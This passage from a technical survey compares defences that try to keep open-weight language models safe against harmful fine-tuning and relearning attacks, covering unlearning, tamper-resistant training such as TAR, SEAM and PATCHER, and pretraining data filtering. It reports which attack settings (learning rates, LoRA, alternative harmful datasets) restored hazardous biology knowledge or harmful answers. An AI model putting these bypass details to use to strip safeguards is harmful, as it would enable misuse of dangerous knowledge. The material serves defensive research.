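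*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with a retrained model. After models had unlearned a tenth of a dataset, they were fine-tuned on a random tenth of the forgotten part. Recovery was measured by extraction strength, which is high when a model can reproduce the rest of an answer from a short opening. It stayed low throughout for the retrained model but rebounded sharply for ordinary RMU. Before any relearning, ordinary RMU had been within 0.04 of the retrained model when unlearning a tenth of TOFU, on a combined score from 0 to 1 for memorisation, privacy and usefulness. Tests that only check a model's answers after unlearning can therefore miss knowledge that brief fine-tuning brings back.

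For dangerous knowledge, a retrained model is rarely available, so researchers often compare with the model before unlearning. This comparison at least shows how much the attack data raise the score of a model that still has the knowledge.

### Unlearned Llama models under attack

Rosati and colleagues made that comparison for several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the attack described earlier. Each run stopped soon after the WMDP-Bio score passed 60%, or at about 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, with the average final score in brackets.

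| Method | Start | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
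| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 43 (62.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, every unlearned model in the table passed 60% within 70 steps. The model treated with ELM, another unlearning method, started 28 points below the ordinary Llama model but needed only three more steps than that model to pass 60%. The roughly 140 questions it had seen by then are unlikely to have taught it the answers to other questions on the exam. By contrast, a model pretrained on filtered data was still below 50% after 510 steps at the same rate.

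Two of the methods were meant to resist this kind of attack. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) searches for weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to them should not undo the unlearning. Adding it to NPO raised the number of steps needed to recover the knowledge from 40 to 43 at a learning rate of 0.00001, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues' defence against tampering, failed after 66 steps.

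### Why the learning rate decides the result

The problem with testing only at a low learning rate, described earlier for RMU, is most extreme for TAR. TAR's score rose by less than two points in 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001.

A simple case shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose the loss along one direction is (L/2)·x², where x is the distance from the best value of a weight and L is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is L·x, so one training step turns x into

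(1 − ηL) · x.

A single step at a learning rate of η = 1/L reaches the best value. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes about 230 steps to cover nine tenths of the distance. Above 2/L, x grows with every step and training breaks down. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate.

An attacker will look for a rate just below the point of breakdown, and can find one by trying several. Some of the models seem to have been close to this point, since tripling the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 no longer made the attack on NPO or TAR faster (right-hand columns of the table).

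By the same reasoning, a defender could slow an attack by increasing the distance the weights have to travel or by making the loss curve more sharply. Rosati and colleagues doubt that increasing the distance will work, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push it away with gradient ascent failed. Their defence, SpecDef, increases the curvature instead.

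### Recovery, new learning and repair

Training on exam questions leaves some doubt about how much of the rise in score was new learning. Ataee and Triantafillou removed much of that doubt with an attack that used no exam questions. They trained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the material to be forgotten, making five passes with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001 (roughly 60 steps). The table shows four of their 11 models.

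| Method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack | General exam, before attack | General exam, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

The original model scored 69.8% on biology. Five methods lowered that score without severely damaging the model, but the attack, which used 50 documents, restored 97% to 100% of the lost points in all five cases. ATU had left the model almost unchanged, so it serves as a control. The same documents raised its score by less than a point, so they did little to improve exam technique. They also could not have covered more than a fraction of the 1,273 biology questions. Nearly all of RMU's 36.5-point gain must therefore have come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

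After gradient ascent, the model had collapsed and could no longer answer general questions either. The attack did not repair it, which is the only reason gradient ascent seems perfectly resistant in the table.

Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model, shows the opposite risk. Gradient ascent had reduced its general accuracy to 26.3%, and the attack then raised its average score on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points. A model with such low general accuracy can hardly answer exam questions on any subject, so part of the rise probably came from restoring general ability rather than recovering particular facts. Relearning results are therefore hard to interpret without the model's general accuracy before and after the attack.

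An unlearning method that never worked can also look resistant to further training. With Ataee and Triantafillou's settings, most methods barely changed Qwen3-32B, which still scored about 83% on biology. Further training then had almost nothing to restore, so the gain was close to zero.

Ataee and Triantafillou's TRIAGE framework tries to separate these cases by estimating how sensitive the loss is to each weight and comparing the values before and after unlearning. It estimates sensitivity from the average squared gradient on three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and unrelated text. A large change on unrelated text suggests general damage.

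Across the 11 models, larger changes on the target text went with larger recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Much of that correlation comes from models that unlearning had barely changed, which had nothing to recover. It disappears among the five models that regained what they had lost. The measurements can help identify a badly damaged or barely changed model, but they do not replace testing it with an attack.

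### Recovery from data without the answers

Benign relearning is the return of forgotten material after training on data that do not contain it. It is especially good evidence that unlearning hides knowledge, because the new data cannot have taught the model what comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, and training on general descriptions of the characters brought the passage back. Deeb and Roger reversed the unlearning of business questions from a general exam by training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. Unlearning more likely blocked the model's access to the business knowledge than removed it, and the new training probably restored that access.

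Researchers had mostly attributed benign relearning to a shared topic between the new data and the forgotten material. The BLUR benchmark supported this, since models recovered more of the material when the new data were closer to it in topic. But Yoon and colleagues pointed out that BLUR tested each model after one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some models had trained for more steps than others. They also found that recovery rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related data disappeared.

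In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text produced about as much recovery as descriptions of the characters. That result may overstate how much knowledge returned. The test measured word overlap with the original model's answers, and a damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again will gain some overlap without recovering any facts.

Their experiment on TOFU is more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 invented authors and then made it unlearn ten of them. The test was whether the model would give an author's full name when asked, for example, for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Only the exact name counted. They compared two sets of training data:

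- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born;
- questions that asked for full names in the same form, but about different authors.

The researchers measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from one. The questions about other authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

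With all three unlearning methods tested, training on the questions with the same form restored more names than training on other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions with the same form restored forgotten names. The other questions restored none, even after much longer training, though they could contain the names. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but training on questions with the same form restored them completely.

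The gradients help explain this. In the unlearned model, training on questions of the same form moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have. Unlearning seems to have suppressed a type of answer along with the particular names. A model retrained without the ten authors could not have produced their full names from questions about other people, so the names must still have been in the weights. The experiment is narrow, since the model had learned the names in a short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be spread more widely.

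Yoon and colleagues propose rewording texts in many ways before training a model to forget them. In their tests, this reduced benign relearning, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model. The method should help most against accidental recovery by ordinary users, because an attacker who has the forgotten material can train on it directly.

### Methods that slow relearning

Newer methods are based on an explanation of why relearning is so fast. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary from one text to another. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change.

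Using a simplified, linear model of training, they derive an approximate rule for the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If T is large enough to reverse 90% of the change along one direction, the same attack reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, so that more of the change falls on the minor ones.

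They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with an attack that trained the model on 80% of the forgotten material, then measured recovery on the other 20%. The two parts share as little information as possible, so a rise in the score on the 20% suggests the knowledge was still in the model. The table shows results for one basic method, MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer's output unlike the original. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients.

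| Method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 57.6% on cybersecurity. MCU alone made little difference, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With both, the biology score after the attack was close to guessing, which is roughly what a model without the knowledge should score. The general exam score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%, so the model had kept most of its general ability. To check the explanation, the researchers removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones. In both cases, recovery was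 about three points higher in biology and five or six points higher in cybersecurity.

These results are the best evidence here against the claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge, at least for one kind of attack. However, the method's developers reported them, and SAM also looked promising before Rosati and colleagues tested it at several learning rates. The rule for recovery implies that more or larger steps will reverse more of the change. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reliably reconstruct the minor directions even with unlimited steps, but that argument also relies on their simplified model of training.

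Choi and colleagues keep the usual losses and change how each training step moves the weights. Common optimizers scale the update to each weight separately. The spectral update instead splits the gradient of the whole weight matrix into directions of different strengths, G = UΣVᵀ, and moves the weights by −η·UVᵀ. This drops Σ, which holds the strengths, so the weights move as far along weak directions as along strong ones. In practice the method uses an approximation that takes less compute. When used with RMU, the spectral update pushed activations on the forgotten text further from their original values, and Choi and colleagues suggest that an attack may need more training to undo this change.

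In their relearning test, the spectral versions of gradient difference, NPO and RMU each ended with lower extraction strength than their ordinary counterparts. Spectral NPO stayed close to the retrained model throughout. The attacker had only a tenth of the forgotten data, compared with the 80% that Xiao and colleagues allowed, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who holds most of the data.

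## The view that resistance can be trained into the weights

Ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning optimize a model's behaviour at release, without accounting for how it would behave after someone trains it again. Some researchers want to add this to the training objective. During safety training, the developer attacks a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. If this works, an attacker with realistic resources cannot make the released model harmful by training it further.

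The idea borrows from adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on deliberately distorted inputs until it handles them correctly. Here the developer distorts the model's weights instead of its inputs. Henderson and colleagues tried a version in 2023 on small language models used for classification, and Tamirisa and colleagues extended it to models that generate text. Some researchers had considered the problem intractable. Tamirisa and colleagues offered their results as evidence that progress is possible, but they do not expect such safeguards to stop every attack.

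### The two-level objective

With a(θ) again standing for the weights after an attack on θ, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

J(θ) = λ_TR · E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ_ret · L_ret(θ).

In the inner level, the attack, a simulated attacker starts from θ and takes K ordinary training steps on harmful data to reach a(θ). The outer level, the defence, combines two losses. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is high when the attacked model is unsafe, and E averages it over a set of simulated attacks. The retain loss, L_ret, is high when the unattacked model has lost useful abilities. The two multipliers set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

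Working out how to move θ is hard because a change in θ alters the starting point of the attack and every step that follows. In the earlier example of a single weight with curvature L, a small change in the starting point is multiplied by (1 − ηL)^K over K steps. The equivalent calculation for billions of weights has to include the curvature at every step, which takes too much computation. Developers therefore treat the attack as adding a fixed displacement to the weights. They compute the gradient of the safety loss at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. This assumes the factor is 1. With ηL = 0.001, the true factor is 0.94 after 64 steps and 0.61 after 500, so the error grows with the length of the attack.

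### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies this objective directly. Tamirisa and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it an ordinary safeguard that pushed its activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. They then trained the model for 750 outer steps against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. For biology, they simulated six kinds of attack, combining three arrangements of training data with two learning rates. To save computing time, they measured the safety loss at several points along each attack, so that one 64-step run served as several shorter ones.

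The choice of L_TR was crucial. Earlier work maximized the attacker's own loss, but the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, after which it fell again. TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over the whole vocabulary when it reads hazardous text. Entropy has a maximum, about 11.8 for Llama's 128,256 tokens, so training cannot raise it indefinitely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its run. For refusals, L_TR measures whether the attacked model still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

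The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations and their earlier values. It did not preserve everything, as the table shows. The scores after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks were 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General exam, no defence | General exam, TAR |
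|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR was the only method in the comparison that kept the average score after attack close to random guessing, but it lowered the general exam score by 10.6 points. The multipliers control this trade-off. In the biology model, lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the general exam score from 54.7% to 62.5% and the score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

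The biology average of 35.2% also obscures several failures. Six of the 26 attacks brought the score to between 52% and 68%. Two used LoRA, two used a learning rate ten times lower than any in the simulated attacks, and two varied the rate in cycles. The simulated attacks had all used full-parameter fine-tuning at one of two fixed learning rates. An attacker needs only one successful attack, so the highest score, 68%, matters more than the average.

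Tamirisa and colleagues think developers can repair such gaps by simulating more kinds of attack. An attack that trained on harmless and hazardous data in succession broke an early version of their defence, with an average score of 58.7%. After they added a 64-step attack of this kind to those simulated in training, the score fell to 29.7%. This shows that resistance can extend to much longer attacks of the same kind. It also suggests that the defence depends heavily on the developer anticipating the attack. Attackers can devise new attacks after release, when the developer can no longer change the weights they hold.

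Longer simulated attacks also helped. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied K between 8 and 64, higher values kept the real attacker's loss high for longer. How much longer is less certain. They claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper, from August 2024, but only hundreds in the final version. Outside testers had found that results at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the training data. The team traced this to a bug that had limited their own test attacks to orderings already used in training. After they fixed the bug, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps and varied between runs after that.

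TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks with a small set of harmful conversations, the attack success rate averaged 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than the ordinary model, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Its conversation score had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score by only two points. But when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as a problem for the attacker, though they acknowledge that it would also affect an honest customer whose data happened to include hazardous biology.

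### SEAM and the self-destructing model

SEAM is designed so that an attack damages the model, which in TAR is only a side effect. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences only make an attack harder, because the gradient of harmful data still points towards a more harmful model. They aim to change the model so that following that gradient ruins it.

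Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary useful ones. One attack step of size η changes the useful loss by roughly

−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative and the useful loss rises with every step the attacker takes. SEAM trains for this by minimising

J = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

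L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, which lengthens the attack and gives the damage time to build up. L_up trains the model on refusals, which Wang and colleagues found also preserved usefulness better than training on harmless data did. Minimising the cosine requires curvature information, which they estimate by computing each gradient at the current weights and at very slightly shifted weights, then taking the difference. Adding the cosine term roughly tripled the training time. SEAM controls only the direction of the attacker's next step and does not simulate an attack.

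In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) judge TAR and SEAM to be among the susceptible defences and point out that both still combine a defence loss with a term that preserves usefulness.

In the most demanding of their main tests, Wang and colleagues used seven categories of harmful content to train SEAM into Llama-2-7B, then attacked the model with seven other categories. The table shows the average harmfulness score a classifier gave the model's responses and the model's average score on four standard benchmarks, both as percentages.

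| Attacker's learning rate | No defence: harmfulness | No defence: exams | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Stronger attacks did more damage and produced no harmful answers, as the theory predicts. But the weakest attack, which used the lowest rate, narrowly compromised the SEAM model by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires harmfulness above 10% and an exam average above 30%. An attacker might therefore do better with a weak attack than a strong one.

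Mixing harmful examples into ordinary data did not defeat SEAM at the one attack setting tested. When a fifth of the data was harmful, harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, and the exam average did not fall. Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM resisted attackers who tried to protect the model's abilities by training on useful tasks alongside the harmful data. They still list attacks designed to preserve those abilities as an open problem, and have not tested SEAM on very large models.

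### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) also works without simulating an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, apply RMU's kind of pressure at every layer instead of just one, with the loss

J = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent.

L_stability is the usual loss on harmless text. L_ascent is the loss on harmful text, which training raises as in gradient ascent. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. The reasoning comes from information theory. A later layer can use only the information that earlier layers pass on, so if the activations carry no information about a harmful text, later layers cannot recover that information.

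The researchers attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model's harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise model also learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original.

Protection seems to depend on which layers the defence training changes. Freezing roughly the first ten layers during this training eliminated the protection. A defence that raised the loss on harmful text without adding noise changed mainly the last layers, and it failed against stronger attacks.

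The protection extended to categories of harm left out of the defence training, provided the examples came from the same dataset. Rosati and colleagues report that harmful questions from a different dataset could break it, as could higher learning rates or more data. The need for similar data is a serious limit because they consider it unlikely that a defender will have examples that closely match the attacker's.

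### Vaccine, Booster and one-step attacks

Two further defences simulate an attack as one small disturbance. *Vaccine* (2024) builds on the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces on its safety training data. Each training step makes two passes. The first finds the disturbance to every layer's activations that would most weaken refusals, and the second trains the model to refuse despite it. Storing a disturbance for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers.

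Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, disturb the weights instead. They simulate one harmful training step, which moves the weights from θ to θ′, and add a penalty proportional to

h(θ) − h(θ′),

where h is the loss on harmful data. The difference is the progress the attacker makes in that step, so the penalty favours weights from which a harmful step gains little.

A single step is weak evidence about the effect of an attack of several hundred steps. In Rosati and colleagues' tests at the lowest learning rate, harmfulness after training on 1,000 examples was 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 without a defence. After 10,000 examples, both models scored about 0.73.

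### PATCHER

TAR simulates longer attacks but has to run new ones for every update to the defended model. PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), alternates between two stages and makes long attacks practical by reusing each one many times.

In the attack stage, a copy of the current model trains on harmful answers for 300 steps. The total movement of its weights,

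δ = θ_attacked − θ,

is the attack vector. In the defence stage, the developer keeps δ fixed and trains θ for 1,000 steps on refusals, minimising

L_def = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ).

L_safe is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to refuse with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse as released. A new attack then starts from the updated weights. The main experiments repeat this cycle 15 times with α = 0.5. Over the whole run, PATCHER uses 0.3 attack steps per defence step, whereas TAR runs attacks of 64 steps for each outer step.

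A higher α gave more resistance in tests, but at α = 1 training became unstable and the model sometimes produced incoherent text. The attacks also became less effective as training went on. Each new attack used a fresh sample of harmful data but raised L_safe more slowly than earlier ones had, so resistance to one vector carried over to later vectors from the same source.

### Why longer simulated attacks help

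PATCHER's developers support the design with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. Suppose the real attacker will take T_test steps and the simulated one takes T_train, which is no larger. Let σ be the distance between the gradient the defender uses and the correct one, divided by the size of the correct one. Then, for a small learning rate η,

σ ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

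M₋ and M₊ are upper bounds on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, respectively, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one.

The first part of the bound comes from treating the attack as a fixed displacement, and it grows with the length of the real attack, as in the example with a single weight. The second part comes from stopping the simulation early. Each missing attack step would have moved the weights by η times the harmful gradient, which can change the safe gradient by at most M₊ times the distance moved. Adding up these maximum changes over the missing steps gives the second part, which shrinks as T_train increases and is zero when the simulated attack is as long as the real one.

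Experiments agree with the direction of this result. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300 and gained little after that. But against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps lowers the main part of the bound by at most 13%, whatever the values of M₋, M₊ and G. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit from longer simulated attacks, but it cannot explain how much they helped.

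Reusing the vector for k defence steps adds a term of about η² · M₋ · M₊ · T · k, where T is the length of the attack. Because η is tiny and is squared, the term should matter little for moderate k. In practice, attack success on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 8.8% with k = 200, 11.0% with k = 500 and 18.2% with k = 1,000. The main results use k = 1,000, which needs the least compute of the three settings but gives the weakest defence.

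The proof also assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and learning rate. The results depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Where the 67.5% comes from

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model by current standards. The real attacker trains all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The language model Qwen3-Max then grades the answers to three sets of harmful requests, and only answers with the top grade count as successes. The table compares average results over five runs for PATCHER and for ordinary refusal training on the same safe answers.

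| Source of harmful examples | Test requests | Refusal training only | PATCHER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% | 67.5% |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% | 53.4% |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | 70.4% | 37.1% | 47.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | 29.8% | 18.8% | 36.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HEx-PHI | 66.6% | 47.8% | 28.2% |
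| Toxic-DPO | AdvBench | 76.1% | 71.4% | 6.2% |
| Toxic-DPO | BeaverTails | 25.2% | 15.7% | 37.7% |
| Toxic-DPO | HEx-PHI | 71.1% | 57.3% | 19.4% |

The headline reduction of 67.5% is in the first row, where the real attacker's harmful examples came from BeaverTails. The simulated attacks used different examples from the same collection. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, attack success on the same requests fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. That 4.7-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the undefended model (6.2).

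PATCHER seems to have made the model resistant to weight changes in the directions that fine-tuning on BeaverTails produces, but only partly resistant to changes from other data. RepNoise was similarly weak when the dataset changed, as was TAR when the training method changed. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can choose any harmful data, so the 71.4% figure is a better guide than the 18.2% figure to how well an open-weight release would be protected.

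Changes to the attacker's training method had similar effects, even with BeaverTails data. When the attacker's learning rate was five times the simulated one, PATCHER's average over the three sets of requests rose from about 21% to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for refusal training alone. After two attacks that began with a different kind of loss, PATCHER and refusal training alone had almost the same results, at 44.6% against 46.8% for one attack and 42.1% against 40.7% for the other. PATCHER's developers suggest adding more varied attackers to the training, as Tamirisa and colleagues do for TAR.

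The reported reduction also depends on which model grades the answers. When four other language models regraded the BeaverTails results, all of them ranked PATCHER safest, but they put the reduction on AdvBench at 28% to 30%. Their grades differed from Qwen3-Max's mostly on the undefended model. They gave the top grade to between 20% and 31% of its answers, while Qwen3-Max gave it to 56%. A student who labelled 200 of the AdvBench answers by hand agreed with about 78% of Qwen3-Max's harmful labels.

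PATCHER also helped on larger models, though less. With BeaverTails attacks, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama3-8B, reductions of 41% and 38%. The models differ in more than size, so this is not clear evidence that the method weakens with scale. But more than half the harmful requests still succeeded on Llama3-8B, the largest model tested, even though PATCHER had trained it against this kind of attack.

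### What the defences cost

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with PATCHER took 2.25 hours and 44 GB of memory, compared with one hour and 35 GB for refusal training alone. Running the attack and defence stages in parallel on separate processors cut the time to 1.55 hours but raised total memory to 91 GB. In the same comparison, TAR took 2.5 hours and 71 GB, and Booster took 3.3 hours and 54 GB. TAR's developers used eight processors with 80 GB each for an eight-billion-parameter model and describe scaling to larger models as an unsolved problem. The extra computation is needed only once and is small compared with pretraining, so for a large developer the model's loss of ability probably matters more.

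On that count PATCHER does better than TAR. After full-parameter fine-tuning on mathematics problems, its accuracy was similar to that of the model with refusal training alone, and after fine-tuning on everyday instructions it scored higher on a general exam, 41.9% against 35.7%. The results with LoRA are less clear. PATCHER reached 29.6% on the mathematics problems with full-parameter fine-tuning but only 16.6% or 20.0% with LoRA at the same learning rate, depending on the rank. Its developers suspect that a model trained to ignore small changes to its weights also learns less from them. Their figures only partly support this, because the model with refusal training alone scored 16.0% with LoRA at both ranks. Booster's LoRA scores of 8.0% and 4.3% fit the explanation better.

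## The view that dangerous knowledge should be kept out of pretraining

Refusal training, unlearning and training against simulated attacks all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Some researchers would rather use data filtering, which removes documents or passages on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker can often recover knowledge that a model has suppressed, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject from scratch, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power.

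Filtering also does not require the developer to guess how the attack will work, because the knowledge is missing from the model whichever attack is used. TAR and PATCHER were built to resist particular attacks, so they lost much of their protection when the attacker changed the data or the training method.

If the filter catches everything, a filtered model is the same as the retrained model whose accuracy, A_r(t), is the baseline in a relearning test. It has no leftover knowledge to recover, but A_r(t) may still rise quickly, because knowing general biology can help a model learn a forbidden branch of it. The evidence on filtering conflicts mainly over how quickly this happens.

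### A two-stage filter

In August 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance*, a large test of the idea. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design but different data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included academic papers and worked instructions.

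The filter's first stage searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on sensitive biology, and flags any document that contains at least two. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final mixture. The search takes little compute. On a varied set of test documents, it caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

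In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and releases those it classifies as safe. The researchers' strong filter skips this stage and removes every flagged document. Their weak filter does the same in the main stage of training but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 0.83% as many calculations as training the model. But filtering used nearly a fifth as many processor-hours as training. It occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, while training occupied 128 similar ones for about five days. A developer can reuse the filtered data for several models, though.

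### A harder version of the exam

The researchers found that WMDP-Bio, the usual test, is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, almost twice the score from guessing. Three language models that saw the answer options but not the questions each scored at least 50%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the test.

*Deep Ignorance* therefore relies on two stricter versions. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other, called a cloze test, never shows the model the four options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question and counts the most probable as the model's choice. The table compares the unfiltered model with the strongly filtered one before any attack.

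| Test | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Full WMDP-Bio exam | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| WMDP-Bio without the 405 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| WMDP-Bio as a cloze test | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered the score on the cloze test to the level of guessing. The filtered model still beat guessing on the multiple-choice versions, though on the full exam it scored lower than always picking the longest answer would. The average over four general tests fell by only half a point with the strong filter and rose slightly with the weak one.

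The researchers also checked whether the filtered model scored lower because it had too little practice with exams. They trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, and both gained about two points on the version without shortcuts. The ten-point gap between them remained, so a lack of practice does not explain it.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

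For the main attack, the researchers trained the models on the 24,453 papers about sensitive biology from which they had drawn their list of terms. They made two passes through the papers, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Two of the four runs used full-parameter fine-tuning and two used LoRA.

According to *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after pretraining. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the weights so that activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one.

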